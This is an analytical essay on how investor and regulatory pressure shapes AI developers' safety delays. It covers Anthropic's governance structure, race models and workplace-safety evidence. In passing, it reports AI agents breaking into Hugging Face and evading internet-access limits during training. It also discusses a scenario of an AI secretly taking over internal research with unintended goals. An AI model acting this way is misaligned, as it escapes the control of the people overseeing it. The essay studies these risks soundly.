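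Some buyers may have had no opinion about the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever the company has just announced. The Financial Times, cited by HuffPost Greece, reported that the shares were up 8 per cent at $99 earlier in the day, so about half of the gain came later. That pattern would fit index funds buying before the close, but it would also fit investors taking time to read the essay, which is more than 4,000 words long.

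The rise also seems too large to have been a reward for six weeks of caution. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, so a rise of $14.57 added roughly $260 billion, nearly four times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead, in which case they were responding to its competitive position rather than rewarding safety.

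Financial researchers usually handle such questions by estimating an abnormal return, the part of a price change that the market's movement does not explain:

abnormal return = *R* − *βM*

where *R* is the change in the company's shares, *M* is the change in the market, and *β* is how strongly the shares normally follow the market. If the market had risen by 1 per cent and *β* were 1.5, the abnormal return on 30 November would have been 14.4 per cent. Both of those numbers are invented, and *β* could not have been estimated well, because this was only the seventh day on which the shares had traded.

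Comparing Anthropic's share price with its rivals' would not help much either, because OpenAI has no public share price and Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. The prices of newly listed shares also tend to move a lot. Anthropic's shares had fallen by almost 18 per cent between the opening on 19 November and the close before the announcement, and even after the jump they remained below their opening price.

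Anthropic's share price is evidence against the simple prediction that public investors would immediately punish a developer for announcing a delay. It remains unknown how they would react to a delay that visibly reduced Anthropic's sales, since this one had not yet affected any product.

### How Anthropic limits shareholders' power

Anthropic divided its shares into five classes, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their rights.

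| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9 per cent in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
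| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

#### The founders' share

The single Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. This majority applies to shareholder proposals in general, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out, as well as to the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal to train models faster even if every other shareholder supported it.

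Anthropic's lawyers added the founders' share while preparing the listing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founders' share in the first, which left control with the trust. The change may show that the founders worried about public shareholders, but it also gave the founders power that the trust alone would have held.

A majority of the seven founders decides how the share votes, so four are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, so the other shareholders decide. Seven yes-or-no votes cannot tie, but an abstention or a departure could produce a tie. The arrangement has no fixed end date. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it begins to wind down if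 fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, and then lasts another 450 days.

The founders' share protects them from losing a vote, but shareholders can still sell, and the founders have their own interest in the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. The price rise on 30 November was worth about $3.5 billion to each of them on paper. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal stake, but a founder who wants to give away more money still benefits from a higher price.

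The share also doesn't guarantee caution, because its holders could use the same votes to defeat a proposal for more safety testing. Anyone who trusts the arrangement to slow Anthropic down is relying on the judgement of at least four founders.

#### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Because the Trust chooses most of the directors, an investor who wanted a new chief executive could not simply vote in a friendly board. But the trustees do not run the company day to day, and a majority of the board would have to act on their concerns for anything to change.

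The founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust together, according to thezvi, which regards it as a competent governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trust is a better check on outside investors than on Anthropic's own management. The trust would gain power once most of the founders had left. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that a hostile shareholder could not replace all the directors at once.

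Anthropic's structure also exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules, including the requirement that independent directors choose board candidates. The company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that chooses them. The arrangements that protect management from impatient investors also make it harder for long-term investors to object to a careless decision. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

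#### Public benefit status

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can cite that purpose to defend a delay that lowers profits. But they don't have to put safety first, so they could also defend a quick launch by citing a new model's medical or economic benefits.

The status can't make investors pay more for the shares, and in June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it might lead some to pay less. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares. An investor who bought after reading that warning has weak grounds to complain about a six-week delay.

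None of these protections is known to have been tested. No published account describes a shareholder who asked Anthropic to start pretraining in November or threatened to sell if it waited. The delay therefore fails the first of the four questions, and it isn't evidence that the founders resisted pressure. The founders' control may have discouraged shareholders from applying pressure, but the rising share price may have done so too.

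### OpenAI's pause and its postponed listing

OpenAI has also paused training for safety reasons, but as a private company. It paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In September, after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

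OpenAI paused in September in response to an incident, whereas Anthropic describes its delay as a precaution. OpenAI's pause also covered more of its work than a single training run. OpenAI had no public share price when the pause began, so its managers did not face the prospect of an immediate, visible fall in the company's value.

Private investors can still react, and in some ways they can put more pressure on a company than public shareholders can. A public shareholder who sells takes no money away from the company, because another investor buys the shares. A private investor can refuse to join the next funding round or hold back an instalment, and OpenAI was still counting on money from both that autumn. Anthropic had much less need for new money after its listing, so it may have been freer from investor pressure than OpenAI, even with public shareholders.

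Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to postpone its listing until 2027 to see how the market received other listings. That explanation concerns price and timing, so the postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep its freedom to pause. Waiting may also have delayed the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's investment, since a listing was reportedly one way to release it.

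### Whether safety talk helped to sell the shares

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the delay to one audience as a risk, in a legal document before the listing, and to another as proof of leadership, in a later essay that news outlets around the world covered. The company kept selling new models throughout, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. On this view, Anthropic gave up something nobody could see, without giving up anything that earned money that quarter.

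The second essay appeared after investors had paid for their shares, which does not fit the cruder version of this charge, that Anthropic talked about safety to raise the price of its offering. Such talk could have helped most in the prospectus, but thezvi found that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear costs for safety there. If Anthropic had thought that caution would help sell shares, it would presumably have emphasized it in that document. However, the first essay came before the listing, and a higher share price after the listing still helps founders and employees who sell later.

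The blog's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because no outsider saw the original November date in advance and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough to start. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access and could in principle check when pretraining starts and whether staff respect the 14-day rule. Checking the rule matters more than checking the delay, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and which makes the next model more capable.

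There is better evidence that Anthropic has sometimes given up a competitive advantage for the sake of caution. Amodei wrote on X in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in saying so, but rivals and customers could see that the model was not on general sale. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety, and that rivals may copy the racing as well as the safety practices.

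## When pressure makes a developer accept more risk

A developer that delays releasing a finished model to do more safety work loses income but lowers the chance of an expensive accident. Investors and officials can change both the loss and the benefit of waiting. A simple model of this tradeoff shows when their pressure shortens the delay and when it removes the delay entirely.

### The best delay for one developer

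Suppose that after *t* weeks of safety work, the chance that an AI model causes serious harm is

*r*₀ × exp(−*kt*)

where *r*₀ is the risk when training ends and *k* measures how quickly safety work reduces it. The developer loses *L* if harm occurs (here *L* is the cost of an accident, not of retaliation as in the compliance condition), and each week of delay costs it *d*. Its expected cost is therefore

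*r*₀*L* × exp(−*kt*) + *dt*

Another week of waiting pays off as long as it cuts the expected accident loss by more than *d*. That loss falls by *kr*₀*L* × exp(−*kt*) per week, and setting this equal to *d* gives the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kr*₀*L*/*d*)

If the answer is negative, the developer does best to launch at once.

In an invented example, the initial risk is 5 per cent, *k* is 0.1, *L* is $200 billion and *d* is $0.5 billion. At first, safety work reduces expected losses by $1 billion a week, twice the weekly cost of delay. The best delay is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 weeks, which lowers the risk to 2.5 per cent. If *d* doubles to $1 billion, the logarithm becomes zero and the developer launches immediately, with the full 5 per cent risk.

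Investors can raise *d*, the weekly cost of delay. Suppose an investor has promised $10 billion, and each week of delay adds two percentage points to the chance that it backs out. That adds $0.2 billion to the expected weekly cost. Regulators can lower *d* by getting rivals to wait too, because the developer then loses fewer customers to those rivals. They can also raise *L*, the developer's loss from an accident, by making fines or lawsuits more likely afterward.

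| Situation | Weekly cost *d* | Accident loss *L* | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | 6.9 weeks | 2.5% |
| An investor may back out | $0.7 billion | $200 billion | 3.6 weeks | 3.5% |
| Investors double the cost of waiting | $1 billion | $200 billion | None | 5% |
| Rivals wait too | $0.25 billion | $200 billion | 13.9 weeks | 1.3% |
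| Heavier liability | $0.5 billion | $300 billion | 11 weeks | 1.7% |

If the developer waits at all, the risk at launch is *d*/(*kL*), which does not depend on *r*₀. When a model starts out more dangerous, the developer delays it longer but releases it at the same risk.

Missing a fixed deadline imposes a single cost, rather than one that grows each week. In the first row of the table, launching at once has an expected cost of $10 billion, while waiting 6.9 weeks costs about $8.5 billion in remaining risk and lost income, so the developer gains only about $1.5 billion by waiting. If an investor has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing $10 billion when the launch misses a certain date, the expected loss is $2 billion, which is more than the developer gains from the delay.

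A mild request from officials might persuade a developer that already plans a delay to extend it slightly. Extending it from 6.9 to nine weeks would cost this developer only $100 million on balance and would lower the risk to 2 per cent.

The extra weeks help only if the developer uses them well. If *k* were 0.2, the best delay would still be 6.9 weeks, but the risk at launch would be half as high. If *k* were 0.05, safety work would be too slow to justify any delay. Even without mentioning a launch date, an investor can therefore increase the risk by persuading a developer to move safety researchers to product work.

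### Whose losses count

*L* covers only the developer's own losses. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage in total, and a week's delay still cost $0.5 billion, the best delay for society would be 23 weeks, which would leave a 0.5 per cent risk at launch. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so a small or struggling developer has a low *L* no matter how much harm its model could do.

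Such a developer may also have a high *d*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI startups that run at enormous losses and can lose their investors' backing if revenue does not grow as promised. They would then probably shut down or be forced to sell to owners who want more aggressive growth. A cautious manager who expects to lose the company to such owners might decide that hurrying one launch is safer, even for the public. But that argument is convenient for anyone who wants to hurry, and it could justify almost any launch.

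Investors share the losses from an accident, as Alphabet's did after the error in the Bard advertisement, so an investor who thinks carefully about *L* may want a longer delay than the managers do. Business customers can also push developers toward caution. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. More competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. Audits and fines also increase that investment, but they reduce the profits from using AI models and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but cost the government money.

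In the delay model, the developer knows the commercial cost of an accident, the initial risk, and the speed of safety work. In practice, a developer has to guess all three. Underestimating the initial risk shortens the delay, as pressure does, and an outsider could hardly tell which of the two was the cause.

### What rivals add

The delay model treats *d* as fixed, but much of *d* depends on what other developers do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

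A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and it now runs an extra risk *ε* in that case. The gain and the loss balance when

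*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, they produce these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
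|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

These figures illustrate the formulas and are not estimates of real risk. They are high because at *μ* = 1 a team can make up for the worst possible lack of skill by dropping all precautions. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls to 8 per cent if teams know only their own capability and to 23 per cent if they know everyone's.

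Knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, even though it could be careful if its lead were large. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Investors and regulators are not part of this race, but they could affect *e*. A backer who will fund only the winner raises *e*, while an agreement to share the benefits of success lowers it. An investor with stakes in several developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Anthropic, might also lower it if that investor had enough influence over them.

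The modeled race has a single finish, lets teams choose their safety level only once, and leaves out small accidents. A real developer can lose customers over a failure that harms nobody else, so it has a commercial reason to be more careful than these formulas suggest.

### Races in which investors and regulators could intervene

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that beyond a certain number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of that threshold and lowers it on the other, so more investment does not increase the risk in every market. They explain that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases risk because it moves resources from safety to speed.

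Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a developer has to gain in safety before it will accept another month of delay. The answer is a reduction in cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger of catastrophe, of at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three developers and Gan's other numbers, this comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that slowed all three equally would accept a month of delay for only 0.25 per cent, because nobody would lose ground.

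In Gan's model, investors who pay a premium for first place do more harm than impatient investors. Impatient investors would raise *r*, but doubling it would raise the hurdle only from about 8.3 to 9 per cent. When the prize for first place falls from 50 to 25 per cent of the value, developers cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to about 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. When the prize is 75 per cent of the value, developers spend all their compute outside safety work on capability research.

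The starting figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets *κ* so that racing developers spend half their compute on research. Comparisons between cases are more informative than the risk levels themselves, but they also depend on the assumed starting risk. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points when it starts at 75 per cent and by 21 points when it starts at 25 per cent.

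Two of Gan's results concern restraints that officials have asked for. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the safety benefit it would get if everyone slowed. If every developer raises its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent, research rises to 75 per cent and the risk falls only to 54 per cent, because developers offset part of the benefit by going faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

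*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies another kind of official requirement, a minimum level of safety investment for a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its technology. As the title suggests, the paper focuses on how a minimum set too low can do harm.

In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from customers along the way, and the only accident is a catastrophe that destroys every developer's stake. The model leaves out the ordinary commercial losses from a bad launch, which would fall mostly on one company and slow it down even without a rule.

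#### When rivals can restrain one another

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

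If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on the size of the hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and restraint are possible at a hazard of 0.9. If investors reward capability more and *α* rises to 3, the thresholds rise to 1 and 1.5, and restraint becomes impossible at the same hazard. If *α* stays at 2 and a government instead funds safety research that raises *g* to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint is an equilibrium while constant racing is not.

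Firms in this model can also restrain each other by threatening to race if the other cheats. The threat is weaker if a firm can build a lead in secret. When internal models stay hidden until deployment, a longer lag before deployment gives a firm more to gain from cheating, and at intermediate levels of risk it can make restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could solve this by revealing the company's progress earlier.

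This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, while these two firms can watch each other and respond. Developers that release several models a year are closer to the second situation, so openness about internal progress probably helps more than it harms, at least while those developers are willing to slow down together.

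*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The maximum private risk differed across three versions of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. A game with small stakes can't predict a chief executive's behaviour, but the result suggests that an investor who keeps reminding a developer of a rival's lead could increase risk-taking without making any threat.

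### Rewarding what people can measure

Pressure can also change how a company's staff spend their time, even if the schedule stays the same. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their model, if the employer pays more for measurable results, the employee shifts effort away from everything else.

In a simple version, an employee divides effort between sales, *x*, and safety, *y*. The reward for a unit of effort is *a* for sales and *b* for safety, where *b* may come from conscience or reputation instead of pay. The personal cost of the effort is ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *γxy*. When *γ* lies between 0 and 1, work on one task makes the other more tiring. The employee's best choice of safety effort is

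*y* = (*b* − *γa*)/(1 − *γ*²)

so a higher reward for sales reduces safety effort even if the reward for safety stays the same. With *γ* = 0.5 and both rewards equal to 1, safety effort is 0.67. If the reward for sales rises to 1.5, safety effort halves to 0.33, and at 2 it disappears.

A revenue target like the one Microsoft's executives reportedly gave OpenAI works like a higher *a*, because it can lead a developer to do less safety work without anyone asking for that. Officials can create the same problem when they judge a developer by a single test, as they may have done by focusing on one jailbreak in Fable 5.

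Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests weaker rewards for work that is measured, such as launches, when nobody can measure other work, such as safety, well. A company can also give the two tasks to different people, for example by having a safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. Measuring safety better also helps, but only if the measure is hard to game.

The basic model leaves out rivals and accidents. A company that neglects safety may later lose sales, so a revenue target covering several years would give staff some reason to care about safety. If work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, *γ* is negative and a stronger sales incentive increases effort on both safety and sales. This is plausible for everyday errors but much less so for rare dangers that customers never see.

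### Evidence from workplace injuries

No study has measured how investor pressure affects accidents at AI developers, because there are too few developers and recorded accidents. Workplace injuries, by contrast, are common enough to count, and American companies report them to the government.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that managers who land just above a forecast often took steps to reach it, such as postponing spending.

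One study found that workplace injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher when a company met or just beat the earnings forecast, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reposts an article about the study. OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the rates as about one worker in 24 a year when a company met or just beat the forecast and one in 27 otherwise, in data from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, from 868 companies outside finance and regulated industries.

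The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. This fits the multitask model well, since analysts watch profits every quarter but rarely see a postponed repair. The study is observational, so something else could cause both the injuries and the narrow success in meeting forecasts. A surge in orders is an unlikely explanation, because companies with booming sales should often beat their forecasts comfortably, and companies that did so had fewer injuries.

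Pressure from investors does not always make workplaces more dangerous. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. Yet *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) reports a large and lasting fall in injury rates after these firms bought companies listed on the stock market. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at between 11 and 15 per cent, based on a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safety inspectors also found fewer violations.

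In the study, job cuts under the new owners were concentrated in workplaces with relatively low injury risk, so the fall in injuries did not come simply from closing or outsourcing the most dangerous work. Companies with larger falls in injuries were also more likely to return to the stock market later, so the owners may have profited from the improvement.

An earlier version of the study, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), compared buyouts of listed companies with buyouts of companies that were already private. Injuries fell only at the listed companies, which the paper linked to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results. If that explanation is right, the two studies agree, because pressure to meet the next quarter's forecast harms safety and an owner with a longer horizon can improve it.

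Attention from the stock market is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers of these companies also discuss safety more often when they present their results. Analysts can therefore encourage caution by asking about safety, although they can also encourage cuts if they set targets that managers can only just reach.

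These percentages do not carry over to AI. Injuries happen often enough for managers to learn from them, while a catastrophic failure of an AI model might have no precedent. Rare risks are also harder to measure, which should make the distortion worse. But a serious AI accident could cost a developer far more than an ordinary injury costs a factory, which should make its investors more careful.

For AI developers, the studies suggest looking first at an investor's deadline and what the investor can observe, and then at whether the company is public or private.

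### How pressure for caution can misfire

Officials and campaigners who want caution often ask a developer to postpone a public release. A release is easy to observe, and a delay keeps the model away from criminals for a while. But the developer can keep using the model internally and training the next one. The US request over GPT-5.6, for example, limited which customers could use it, and no published account mentions any limit on OpenAI's internal use.

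Internal use also carries risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that someone could steal a powerful model before its release, and that pre-release testing does little to prevent theft. Employees could also misuse the model. If it is good at AI research, it may help build a more capable successor before anyone outside has examined it.

In the first example, a 6.9-week delay cuts the developer's risk from public release from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If internal use carries another 3 per cent risk, which the delay does not change, the total falls from 8 to 5.5 per cent (adding the two is accurate enough for small risks). The delay therefore reduces the total risk by less than a third, rather than by half.

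A delay could also increase the total risk. A developer that cannot yet sell a model has spare chips and may use them for research or to train the next model. If that raised the internal risk from 3 to 6 per cent, the total risk after the delay would be 8.5 per cent, higher than if the developer had released the model immediately. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often developers use a delay in this way.

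#### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, argues that such delays are a serious problem. The post's main concern is an AI that takes over AI research inside a company while pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That AI could pass those goals to its successors, and by the time a dangerous successor was ready for release, it might be too late to intervene.

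During a delay in public release, a few people at the company would have abilities that nobody else had, outside researchers could not study the model, and the public would not know how far AI had advanced. The author tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use, and thinks releasing Mythos soon after training would probably have been better.

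The post gives several reasons for doubt. Holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term, and it gives defenders time to prepare. A public release lets rivals use the model for their own AI research, which could speed up the whole race. Finally, a delayed release might be a first step toward slowing development.

The case for delaying a release depends on the danger. It is good when a model can find software flaws that defenders could fix in a few weeks, as Anthropic's partners were trying to do with Mythos. It is much weaker when the main concern is what the model might do inside the company. Anthropic addressed that concern more directly when it later decided to postpone a training run and wait before using new models for capability research.

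Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that official requests for delay could also make voluntary restraint between rivals harder to sustain, because a longer wait before release gives a developer more time to build a secret lead. Independent evaluators with access to internal models would reduce this problem.

#### Concealment

Pressure to delay can also discourage honesty. Suppose that telling officials about a dangerous ability leads to a six-week delay, which costs the developer $3 billion at $0.5 billion a week. If the developer hides the ability instead, and has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and losing $20 billion, its expected loss is $2 billion. A developer that cared only about money would hide the ability. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent, the expected loss would be $4 billion and the developer would report it.

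A less dishonest company could avoid running tests whose results it would have to report, or argue that a launch does not count as a release. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Microsoft's Bing tests in India show how much depends on the stage at which a checkpoint applies, although neither company is known to have been avoiding a request for delay.

Officials can make reporting more attractive by protecting companies that come forward early and by limiting any delay to the time needed for repairs. They can also use independent testing and whistleblower protections to increase the chance of discovering unreported problems.

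#### Regular checks instead of a single checkpoint

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, for example every quarter, instead of making public release the main safety checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she says that companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch quickly that any test or approval required before release "could easily turn out to be rushed".

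In the delay model, a test required before launch costs *d* for every week it takes, so investors and managers want it to finish quickly. A quarterly assessment happens whether or not a launch is near, so evaluators can take another week without delaying a product. It would also cover models a company never intends to sell. Because the date is fixed in advance, requesting an assessment would not reveal that officials were worried about a particular model.

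However, a quarter is a long time in AI development. A company could finish a model just after one assessment and use it for almost three months before the next. An extra check when a company first uses a much more capable model internally would close most of that gap, but it would bring back some of the time pressure that Toner wants to avoid.

Some checks also must happen before release, above all for models whose weights the developer publishes. Even a model kept on the company's servers can do harm before the next quarterly review. Regular assessments would still make pre-release checks easier, because evaluators would already know the model and could spend the last weeks before release on the remaining problems.
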